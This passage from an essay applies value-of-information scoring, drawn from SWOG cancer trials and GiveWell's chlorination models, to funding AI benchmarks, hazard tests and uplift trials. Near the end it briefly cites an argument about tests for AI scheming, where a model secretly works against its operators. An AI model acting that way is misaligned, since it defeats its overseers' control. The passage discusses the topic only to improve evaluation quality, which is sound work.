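| Cancer | Patients in trial | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
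|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown primary site | 600 | $16.4 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder | 616 | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast | 276 | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | 132 | $0.73 billion | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast | 60 | −$0.033 billion | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast | 1,000 | −$0.067 billion | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | 219 | −$1.1 billion | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal | 86 | −$1.1 billion | 2.22 | 2.50 |
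| Colorectal | 102 | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The committee changed eight of the nine scores, seven of them for the worse. Scores worsened by an average of 0.55 for proposals with negative estimated values and 0.05 for the others. Carlson and colleagues found no significant association, and with so few proposals the difference could be chance. No proposal moved between approval and rejection. The proposal with by far the highest estimated value started with the worst score and kept it.

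The five negative values are odd, since information can't hurt someone who uses it well. They arose mainly because many of the drugs cost more than their health benefits were worth at $150,000 per QALY. Presumably, doctors in the model would prescribe an effective drug anyway. Investigators complained that counting drug costs penalized them for prices they didn't control, so Carlson and colleagues added a version without treatment costs, in which all nine values were positive.

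Delay also greatly reduced the number of patients each trial would benefit. Carlson and colleagues assumed that a result would stay relevant for ten years, and allowed for the time needed to recruit and follow patients. Their totals imply that each trial would benefit about two to six years' worth of patients, compared with 8.5 years' worth if results were available immediately.

The specialists found it hard to say how uncertain they were about a treatment. To limit optimism, Carlson and colleagues either surveyed the whole committee for the disease being studied, not just the people proposing the trial, or used how often SWOG's past trials had met their goals. Of the 12 members who answered a survey at the end, five wanted to keep the method, five were neutral and two were opposed.

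Some newer guidance makes the score a criterion for funding. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* (January 2026), which covers research on how to run trials, encourages more research on a recruitment method if that research could bring in at least 4.71 extra participants per 1,000. But this threshold is the median for existing methods, so half of them pass regardless of how the research compares with other uses of the money.

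### GiveWell's model of a water trial

GiveWell directs donors' money to programmes in poor countries and compares them by how much good they do per dollar relative to giving cash to very poor households. A programme rated 10x does ten times as much good per dollar as cash. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million, specifically to inform later funding, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26*.

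Dan Brown, a programme officer there, set out a simple version of the calculation in slides (Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*). It amounts to

value of a study = P × F × G × A ÷ C

where P is the chance that the study changes funding, F is the money it would redirect each year, G is how much more good that money would then do, A is the number of years after discounting, and C is the study's cost. In Brown's example, a $2 million study has a 30% chance of moving $10 million a year for ten years from programmes rated 10x to one rated 11x. Its value is 0.3 × 10 × 1 × 8.1 ÷ 2, or about 12x, so it is a slightly better use of money than the programmes themselves.

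GiveWell used a fuller version for a proposed $10 million trial of whether chlorinating drinking water saves young children's lives. It expected to spend $46 million a year on water treatment if the trial did not go ahead.

| What the trial suggests about water treatment | Probability | Change in yearly funding | Extra good done by that money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than expected | 15% | −$14 million | 2x |
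| About as expected | 70% | None | None |
| Better than expected | 15% | +$39 million | 2x |

With a 5% discount rate over ten years, this comes to 12x, the figure in GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago* (January 2023). GiveWell then subtracted 20% for the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion and 10% for the chance that someone else would pay for the trial, and added 30% for its influence on other funders, so the adjustments cancelled out.

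Most of the inputs were guesses, and the result depended heavily on them. If the probability of each change had been 12% instead of 15%, the trial would have scored just under 10x, GiveWell's threshold for funding. The model also started counting benefits after one year, although GiveWell didn't expect results until about the end of 2026. If the first three of the ten years had passed before results arrived, the value would have been about 8x.

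A year later, GiveWell raised the probability of each change to 33%, which doubled the estimate to 25x. It also raised the bonus for influencing other funders from 30% to 100%, which brought the total to 42x. The new bonus came from a rough calculation that started from $140 billion of spending on access to water, but the World Bank passage quoted in support gives $140 billion as aid for all sectors combined. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago* (January 2024) warns that the estimate is highly speculative.

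GiveWell twice gave a 60% chance that it would fund the main phase of this research, first by September 2023 and then by September 2024, but it met neither date. In September 2025 it still didn't know whether a large enough trial was feasible, according to its *Lookback*, a review of an earlier grant for chlorine dispensers. So nobody can yet check whether the trial would change funding as the model predicted.

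### The studies that changed funding

A much cheaper study of the same subject did lead to a change. In 2022 GiveWell granted about $65 million to the charity Evidence Action for dispensers that let people add chlorine to their water. An independent study in Kenya then suggested that far fewer people used the dispensers than the charity's monitoring indicated. GiveWell paid about $926,000 for household surveys in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action* justified the cost by comparing it with more than $70 million in related grants, and named two funding decisions that the results would inform.

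GiveWell reported that the surveys found roughly 2 million users instead of 5 million. One possible reason for the difference was that Evidence Action's staff had judged chlorine levels by eye against a colour wheel. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence even when it's hard* reports a 70% fall in the number of people with detectable chlorine in their water. In *Looking Back to Give Better*, GiveWell attributed its decision not to renew the funding to this finding.

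The surveys may not have been solely responsible. Before the results came in, GiveWell had already lowered its estimate for the original grant to 5x, half its threshold, though it thought a renewal might score higher. It had also stopped funding the dispensers in Kenya in 2024, mainly because its threshold had risen.

The case also shows that a formal model can value only the uncertainties that someone thought to include. GiveWell's model of the mortality trial left out the chance that the charity's count of dispenser users was badly wrong, yet that error changed its funding before the trial could begin.

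Brown gives two other examples. GiveWell spent about $4 million on a trial of New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell had said beforehand, in *IDinsight — Endline Evaluation of New Incentives RCT* (2020), that the result would be a key input to its decision on the charity. The effect was 1.7 times as large as GiveWell had guessed, and more than $100 million in grants followed. In the second example, a $250,000 contribution helped fund a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that encouraged seasonal migration. The trial found that the programme worked much less well than earlier trials had suggested. Brown says that without this finding, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year.

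These cases are good evidence that studies can redirect money, but not that scoring studies in advance helps a funder choose better ones. GiveWell picked the examples, and its staff describe the framework as only "one input" (Brown, Salisbury and Ball, 2025, *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*). The British and American pilots tested the effect of scores more directly. Neither found that scores changed a funding decision, although SWOG's committee did revise its ratings.

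The estimates behind the scores can also be far off. GiveWell (2025) raised its estimate for its first New Incentives grants from about 11x to about 25x. One of its programme directors called such estimates "pretty noisy" in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026). An error of 14x is much larger than the gains of 1x or 2x that Brown's example and the water model depend on.

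### What an AI funder can borrow

GiveWell's most useful practice is writing down separate guesses that someone can later check. In a model for a trial of eyeglasses, for example, GiveWell put the chance that it would fund the programme without the trial at 60% to 80%, depending on how high its threshold turned out to be. In *Center for Effective Global Action at UC Berkeley*, which describes a grant to look for possible follow-up studies, GiveWell gave a 5% chance that any study funded as a result would affect more than $10 million of its spending by the end of 2020. A funder of AI tests could make the same kind of forecast about a company's release decision.

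That forecast would be harder to make, because GiveWell mostly predicts its own behaviour, under a threshold it sets. Even so, it was wrong twice about when it would fund the water trial. Medical funders can also estimate uptake from past trials, whereas AI testing has no record of comparable length. For example, *Association of National Cancer Institute–Sponsored Clinical Trial Network Group Studies* relates SWOG trials reported between 1980 and 2017 to treatment guidelines and drug approvals.

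The ten-year horizon suits AI measurements even less well. Chlorine will affect water the same way in 2035 as it does now, but developers replace leading AI models within months. If the water trial's result could guide only one year of spending, its value would fall from 12x to about 1.5x. An AI result can stay useful longer if it concerns something that changes slowly, such as how badly software developers misjudge their own productivity.

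Health and poverty funders also disagree less about what they want. They do have disagreements, but neither field has a dispute like the one over whether faster AI progress is good or bad. GiveWell surveyed people like those its programmes serve and then roughly doubled the weight it gives to preventing a young child's death, relative to raising a poor person's income. SWOG's investigators objected to counting drug prices.

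These models also leave out a steering effect, because a drug trial doesn't make the disease worse. GiveWell worried that survey visits might remind households to use chlorine, but that would only bias the results and might even do some good. The closest equivalent is GiveWell's bonus for influencing other funders, which was positive in both versions of the water model. This is reasonable when the other funders also want fewer children to die. For a published AI benchmark, the same adjustment could be negative.

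## Scoring a proposed AI measurement

A grantmaker comparing proposals for AI measurements can start from GiveWell's arithmetic and add terms for useful life and acceleration. The procedure below does this, drawing on the cases already described. There is no sign that any AI funder uses it.

### The procedure

1. Name the decision that the result should inform, the person or body that will make it, and the date.
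2. Write down the possible results and what the decision-maker would do after each. If the action is the same every time, the decision value is zero, and the proposal has to rest on its forecasting value.
3. Estimate the gain if the decision-maker uses the result.
4. Multiply the gain by the uptake, the counterfactual share and the useful life.
5. Subtract the expected acceleration of AI, multiplied by the counterfactual share.
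6. Divide by the cost and compare the answer with other uses of the money.

In symbols,

net score = V × u × c × ℓ − A × c

where V is the gain if used, u the uptake, c the counterfactual share, ℓ the useful life as a fraction of the period in which the decision is open, and A the number of days by which the measurement would bring advanced AI forward if nobody else supplied anything like it. The gain comes from the second step:

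V = sum over results of [ P(result) × (worth of the new action − worth of the planned action) ]

with both actions valued in the light of that result. This is the expected value of sample information in another form, and for the hazard example it again gives 7.6.

Both halves of the score need the same unit. A funder who thinks faster AI is harmful can conveniently use the harm from one day's acceleration. A gain of 40 then means that the funder would accept AI arriving 40 days sooner in exchange for the better decision. Few people have a ready estimate of how many days they would accept, but anyone who funds a public benchmark while worrying about acceleration has already made one implicitly.

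### Three invented proposals

Suppose a funder receives three proposals, each aimed at a decision that somebody will make in the next 20 months.

The first is for a public benchmark of whether AI agents can do professional tasks that take a person a day. A ministry does not plan to seek legal powers to require tests of such agents. There is a 20% chance that the scores will be high enough to change its mind, and in that case seeking the powers would be worth 200, so the expected gain is 20% of 200, or 40.

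Another applicant proposes a private hazard test, tied to a threshold in a developer's safety policy. The developer plans moderate safeguards for its next model. The test has a 20% chance of an alarming result, in which case stronger safeguards would be worth 100. It has a 50% chance of a clearly reassuring result, in which case giving more scientists full access would be worth 20. The expected gain is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 30.

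The last proposal is an uplift trial that measures how much AI speeds up AI researchers. A regulator currently has no plans to monitor research inside AI companies. If the trial found a large speed-up, which has a 25% chance, the regulator would start monitoring, and that would be worth 200. The trial's expected gain is therefore 0.25 × 200 = 50.

| | Public agent benchmark | Private hazard test | Uplift trial |
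|---|---|---|---|
| Gain if used | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| Uptake | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Useful life | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected benefit | 2.4 | 3.24 | 4.8 |
| Acceleration if nobody else supplies it | 3 days | 0.5 days | 0.1 days |
| Acceleration × counterfactual share | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Net score | 1.2 | 3.09 | 4.72 |
| Cost | $1 million | $1 million | $4 million |
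| Net score per $1 million | 1.2 | 3.09 | 1.18 |

The trial has the highest net score, but its score per dollar is no better than the benchmark's. The hazard test scores more than two and a half times as much per dollar as either. A funder with $4 million and no other good proposals might still choose the trial, since the benchmark and the hazard test together score 4.29 and would leave $2 million unspent.

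The benchmark's score is the most fragile. It falls to zero if the benchmark brings AI forward by 6 days instead of 3, because the harm (6 × 0.4 = 2.4) then equals the benefit. It also turns negative if uptake is below 0.15. At an uptake of 0.1, the benefit is only 0.8 and the net score is −0.4, so the funder would spend a million dollars and do net harm. The hazard test breaks even at 10.8 days of acceleration and the trial at 6, both far above their estimates.

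The counterfactual share multiplies both terms, so it changes the size of the score but not its sign. Funding a harmful benchmark does less harm per dollar if somebody else would probably have built it, but the benchmark is still not worth funding.

Useful life depends on what the funder knows about when the decision will be made. The table assumes that it could come at any time in the 20 months. The benchmark takes five months to build and then stays useful for 10 of the 20 months, or 0.5. The hazard test is ready after four months and stays useful for 12. The trial's results arrive after a year and are useful for the last eight months. If the regulator and the ministry were instead certain to decide in month 20, useful life would be the probability that the result was available and still informative then. With probabilities of 0.9 for the trial and 0.2 for the benchmark, the trial's score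 would rise to 2.68 per million and the benchmark's would fall to −0.24. A funder who doesn't ask about the decision date can therefore rank the proposals wrongly, even with good estimates of everything else.

A funder who sees no harm in acceleration can't use a day of acceleration as a unit, but can still count the same gains without subtracting anything for acceleration. A third funder might welcome faster AI as much as the original funder fears it.

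| Net score per $1 million | Public agent benchmark | Private hazard test | Uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is harmful | 1.2 | 3.09 | 1.18 |
| Acceleration is neutral | 2.4 | 3.24 | 1.2 |
| Acceleration is equally beneficial | 3.6 | 3.39 | 1.22 |

The hazard test scores higher for the first two funders, so they could agree to pay for it without settling their disagreement. The benchmark scores higher only for someone who values a day of acceleration at least 80% as much as the original funder dislikes it. In practice, funders would probably assign different gains too. Someone who welcomes faster AI may see new government powers as a drawback, and would then give the benchmark a much lower gain.

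### Evidence for the inputs

Most of these inputs are guesses, but the earlier cases provide some evidence about what is plausible.

| Measurement | Who used it, and for what | Useful life | Evidence of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench and LAB-Bench | British and American institutes, for tests before release | Models matched experts on parts of LAB-Bench within a year | None found |
| METR's task horizon | Forecasters, for timelines; Sequoia, as a reason to invest | About 14 months before models outgrew the tasks | Investors cited it; no known developer target |
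| METR's 2025 developer trial | Forecasters, to lower estimates of AI's help with research | Under a year for the slowdown; longer for developers' misjudgement | None found |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Forecasters, in prediction markets | 14 months | OpenAI advertised its score |
| SWE-bench Verified | Developers, in launch announcements | 18 months | Researchers trained models on similar tasks |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Anthropic, in assessing a threshold | None for that threshold | No clear evidence |
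| Laboratory trial of novices | Forecasters, for the risk of outbreaks | Newer models were out before the results | None found |
| AISI's cyber ranges | Ministers and Ofcom, in letters to companies | Months; a model beat the hardest range on first use | None found |

Forecasters appear in half of the rows. Documented changes to a decision are much rarer, which is a reason to start with a low estimate of uptake and ask the applicant for evidence that it should be higher.

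*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports similar findings from interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used AI benchmarks at work or decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, and researchers often accepted a higher score as progress in itself. Product and policy staff often found benchmarks, including some that their own organisations had built, inadequate for substantive decisions. They needed to know whether a model was good or safe enough, and they could not learn that from a score ten points above another model's. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

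Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A research engineer told Hardy and colleagues that a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project, whereas a good result usually led to more testing. So a funder should estimate uptake separately for each result. But bad results may not have more influence in hazard tests, because acting on an alarming result may mean giving up sales, whereas dropping a model that scores poorly protects the company's own product. The developer in the invented proposal has a policy for responding to an alarming result, so uptake for that result might be 0.8. Uptake for the reassuring result might be 0.2, since no developer appears to have relaxed a safeguard after the laboratory trial. The average of the two, weighted by their gains of 20 and 10, is 0.6, the figure in the table.

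We can't get a probability from the interviews, because Hardy and colleagues counted passages in the transcripts, not decisions. They labelled 10 passages as describing a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing an influence on a decision and two as describing no influence. People who had rejected benchmarks also made up a much smaller part of the sample. The 0.3 for the ministry is therefore a guess, and perhaps too high. In a reply to Guthmann's *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026), a forum post that lists arguments for and against such work, one reader guessed that politicians care more about what AI can obviously do, such as write good code, than about benchmark scores. The British ministers' letter partly fits this, because a model that completes a simulated attack on a company is easier to picture than a score of 73%.

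The main argument for scoring the counterfactual share is that philanthropists should not pay for what companies will build anyway. A developer that sells coding tools needs good tests of coding, so a grant for another coding test may only save the developer money. Critics of evaluation grants say that such a funder does the developers' work for them, and they want applicants to explain why commercial incentives would not produce the same test. A private hazard test may also fail this requirement, because a developer with a safety policy needs such tests to apply the policy, so the proposal above gets only 0.3. The uplift trial gets 0.8 because companies have less reason to pay for a slow experiment that could make their products look bad.

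GiveWell makes a similar deduction, which it calls funging, for money that would have come from elsewhere. In a simplified model of mosquito nets in Uganda, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) reduces the value of a grant by 33%, with a range from 14% to 58%. GiveWell has studied mosquito nets for years and is still this unsure what others would have paid for, so an estimate of 0.4 for an AI benchmark could easily be off by a factor of two.

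The formula uses one counterfactual share for both terms, but the shares can differ. If developers have other targets but the public has no other source, the benchmark's share might be 0.8 for the information and 0.1 for the acceleration. Its net score would then be 4.8 − 0.3 = 4.5, nearly four times the original figure. If developers would have published the same scores anyway, but the new tasks are much better for training, the share is low for the information and high for the acceleration, and the score could be negative. A funder should therefore ask separately who else would have told the public and who else would have given developers the target.

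Useful life is the best-documented factor. In a recorded conversation, staff at Epoch AI estimated that most benchmarks last for months and very good ones for a year or two, which agrees with the table. The invented proposal's ten months is therefore reasonable for a good public benchmark, provided that scores stay near the ministry's threshold for that long.

Acceleration is the hardest input to estimate. The proposal's figure of about 3 days assumes that a benchmark makes AI progress 1% faster during its ten useful months, and that 1% is invented. The researchers Hardy and colleagues interviewed thought that benchmarks drive their field. One said a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem, and another said a paper that does not beat the benchmark will not get published. Hardy and colleagues also describe a precedent from the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA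 paid for a standard test of speech recognition. Progress sped up because researchers could measure each small improvement themselves instead of waiting for infrequent evaluations. These accounts are evidence that benchmarks speed up progress, but they do not show by how much, and a field with no standard test gains more from its first than AI now gains from another.

If a funder calculates the acceleration by counting only the time until a substitute would have appeared, the figure already accounts for what others would do. Multiplying it by the counterfactual share would adjust for this twice.

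All three costs are ordinary and fall within the range of grants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offers up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. That funding is for projects of one to three years and is not limited to measurements.

### Changing the design

A score is most useful before the funder awards the grant, when it can still ask for a different design. The public benchmark has the most room for improvement.

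| Design of the agent benchmark | Uptake | Useful life | Acceleration | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 days | 1.2 |
| Private tasks, public scores | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1 day | 2.0 |
| Ministry commits in advance | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 days | 3.6 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 day | 4.4 |

Uptake is slightly lower in the table for private tasks, because sceptics can't inspect them. One compromise is to publish some tasks and keep the rest private. Coefficient Giving asked applicants in 2025 to keep a representative private set and to measure how differently models perform on the public and private sets, which shows users how far to trust the public score. Keeping tasks private takes some effort, because anyone who tests a model through a company's servers sends that company the questions. One engineer in the interviews by Hardy and colleagues said his team made sure model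 providers would neither keep its data nor train on it.

Keeping the tasks private can reduce acceleration from developers, who learn from the tasks, but not from investors, who respond to the scores. Limiting the investors' response would require delaying the scores or giving them only to the decision-maker. The table assumes that developers account for 2 of the 3 days of acceleration and investors for 1, and that the scores stay public.

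A delay can also remove most of the investors' day, but it shortens the scores' useful life for everyone without early access. If the ministry is the only user the funder cares about, showing it the scores in confidence and publishing them six months later sacrifices little of their value. If the funder hopes to inform many people, the delay may do more harm than good, because the public would miss six of the ten months in which the scores are useful.

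A commitment from the decision-maker helps more than private tasks do. It doubles the uptake and triples the net score, because the benefit doubles while the harm stays the same. The ministry might, for example, commit in writing beforehand to seek new powers if agents complete half of the tasks. Publicity could also raise uptake, but it would attract developers and investors too. If a publicity campaign doubled uptake but also raised the acceleration from 3 days to 9, the net score would be back at 1.2. Commitments can lapse, as Anthropic's did, so the funder should discount a promise by the chance that the decision-maker will break it. If a promise would raise uptake to 0.6 but has only an even chance of surviving a change of minister, the expected uptake is 0.45.

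If an official won't name any score that would change the plan, the uptake is probably close to zero. But some officials may be bad at predicting their own reactions, so a funder could show them a few invented results and ask what they would do on the next working day.

Collecting forecasts before the measurement exists takes even less work. METR (2025) did this with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Respondents estimated the probability that AI progress would accelerate threefold before 2029, and then how probable this would be if AI systems achieved various results on tests of AI research.

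| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Both groups agreed that they would learn little from scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected such scores by 2027. If an AI succeeded at month-long projects, the gap between the groups' medians would shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their forecasts. A funder who had asked these questions first would have had a reason to pay for tests of month-long projects rather than another test of day-long tasks.

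The survey also shows where measurement would not help. Experts gave each of four extreme consequences for society, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, a median probability above 18%, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close that gap. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was small and some participants seem to have understood the questions differently. Even weak evidence may still be useful for choosing between two expensive tests.

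In the invented trial, suppose that a $50,000 survey of the regulator's staff would establish for certain whether any result could change their minds, and that there is a 30% chance that none could. The uptake of 0.3 is an average over both possibilities, so uptake would be 0 if no result could change their minds and about 0.43 if one could. Running the survey first would give the funder a 30% chance of avoiding a useless $4 million trial. If the survey showed that a result could change their minds, the trial would score about 1.7 per million instead of 1.18. Surveying the same people again after the trial would show whether they changed their minds as they had predicted. After doing this for a dozen grants, the funder would have a record from which to estimate uptake, which nobody in AI measurement has now.

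### Objections to scoring

A score of 3.09 is much less exact than it looks. If each of the four numbers behind the benefit is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25. Per million dollars, the benchmark could then score from −0.1 to 4.2, the hazard test from 1.3 to 7.1 and the trial from 0.5 to 2.7, before allowing for any error in the acceleration. These ranges overlap, so the ranking is only a weak reason to prefer one proposal to another.

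GiveWell has the same problem, even though its data are better. In its simplified model, nets have 18 times the value of cash transfers, with 25th and 75th percentiles of 7 and 27. GiveWell publishes such ranges partly to remind its own staff not to rely on the estimate alone, and it also considers expert opinion and the applicant organisation's record. It also warns that simulating uncertain inputs can't reveal whether the model has the right structure. Structure is a concern for AI tests. For example, the formula has no term for damage to outsiders, which a cyber evaluation would need if its agents might escape.

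This objection applies less to the break-even points than to the scores. Reviewers who can't agree whether the benchmark's acceleration is 2 days or 4 may well agree that it is below 6. The break-even points also let them see which input the choice depends on. If that input is the ministry's uptake, the next step is to call the ministry rather than refine the other three numbers.

Applicants have good reason to be optimistic, and their overstatements compound because the score multiplies its inputs. An applicant who overstates each of the benchmark's four inputs by only 25% raises its net score from 1.2 to about 4.4, even with an honest figure for acceleration. GiveWell checks charities' cost figures against other sources. It also cuts the estimated effect of childhood deworming on adult income by 87%, because nobody has replicated the trial behind it and the result seems implausibly large.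 An AI funder could ask applicants only for facts, such as who will decide, when, and what the tasks are, and estimate the probabilities itself after talking to the decision-maker. GiveWell admits that it can't tell whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, since it rarely observes the true values.

Even a funder whose estimates are right on average will tend to choose projects it has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimate should be expected to be worth less than that estimate, because a large positive error is one way an option can come out highest. If three proposals are all worth nothing, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean zero and the same standard deviation, the highest estimate will average 0.85 standard deviations above zero.

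The effect is worse when some estimates are much less certain than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of them with errors four times as large as the rest. Both halves were equally good on average, but the project with the highest estimate came from the uncertain half 93% of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the uncertain half saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate from all 30. Among proposed AI measurements, the uncertain half would be those said to have a small chance of changing a very important decision.

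The standard correction pulls each estimate towards what a typical project is worth:

adjusted score = α × estimate + (1 − α) × typical score

α = 1 ÷ [ 1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true scores)² ]

Suppose a typical measurement proposal scores 1 per million and true scores have a spread of 1. If the errors for the benchmark and the hazard test also have a spread of 1, α is 0.5 and their scores become 1.10 and 2.05. If the funder knows more about trials, and the errors for the trial have a spread of only 0.5, α is 0.8 and the trial's score becomes 1.14. The hazard test still scores highest, but by much less, and the trial now scores slightly higher than the benchmark.

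The correction requires new guesses because, as titotal points out, nobody observes the spread of the true scores or of the errors. A funder can partly estimate both by having two people score every proposal independently. Half the variance of the difference between their scores estimates the variance of the errors, and subtracting this from the total variance gives an estimate for the true scores. This method misses any errors that both scorers share. Relying on intuition instead doesn't avoid the problem, because a gut feeling is also an estimate with errors, probably larger ones. GiveWell prefers to be sceptical about each input, arguing that people have better intuitions about single inputs than about the final figure. This approach suits AI funders too, though titotal doubts that it fully allows for the effect of choosing the top-scoring proposals from a long list.

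Another objection is that the procedure ignores uses nobody planned. Step 1 asks for a named decision, but some of the most valuable results may matter for decisions that don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) starts from broad questions instead, such as whether AI systems can improve at a task by repeating it. Epoch AI tests this by having models replay a long strategy board game, and so far they have improved little, if at all. A positive result would matter to almost everyone who tests models before release, because a model that keeps learning afterwards could become more capable than the tests showed. The benchmark's value therefore depends partly on how many other tests a positive result would make less reliable, and a single ministry or company would not mention this when naming its own decision.

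A funder can allow for such uses, but should say how large they would have to be. To match the hazard test, the agent benchmark would need unplanned uses worth 1.89, or nearly 80% as much as its planned use. This is possible for a public benchmark that many people will see. But unplanned users include investors and rival developers, so the allowance should sometimes be negative.

Finally, a bad evaluation can do harm even if it accelerates nothing. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* describes evaluations as a way to direct scarce researchers and money to the most serious threats. An evaluation that overstates one threat draws them away from others. His example is a test for scheming, which is when a model secretly works against its operators. If the test can't distinguish scheming from following instructions, a high rate of bad behaviour does not show that the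 danger is large.

The score can represent this with a negative gain. Suppose the funder in the hazard example starts with a probability of 0.10 and so does not plan to act. A test that is right 80% of the time would be worth 1.2. But suppose the test has poor controls and gives a positive result in 60% of cases with no hazard, while the funder still believes the rate is 20%. The funder will act after every positive result and, on average, be 6 worse off than with no test.

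Mayne considers the reply that frightening demonstrations attract people and money to AI safety, which makes up for some misallocation. He expects the total effect on resources to be positive, but he thinks the reply leaves out other harms: the field loses credibility if it keeps exaggerating, the new money continues to fund work on the threat that attracted it, and poor tests make it hard to know whether anyone is making progress on a solution.

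A misleading test does more harm when uptake is high, because the decision-maker acts on its errors more often. An advance commitment to act on the result, which was the most valuable change to the benchmark, has the same effect. Before asking a ministry or developer to make that commitment, a funder should therefore pay for control conditions that show how often the test raises a false alarm.
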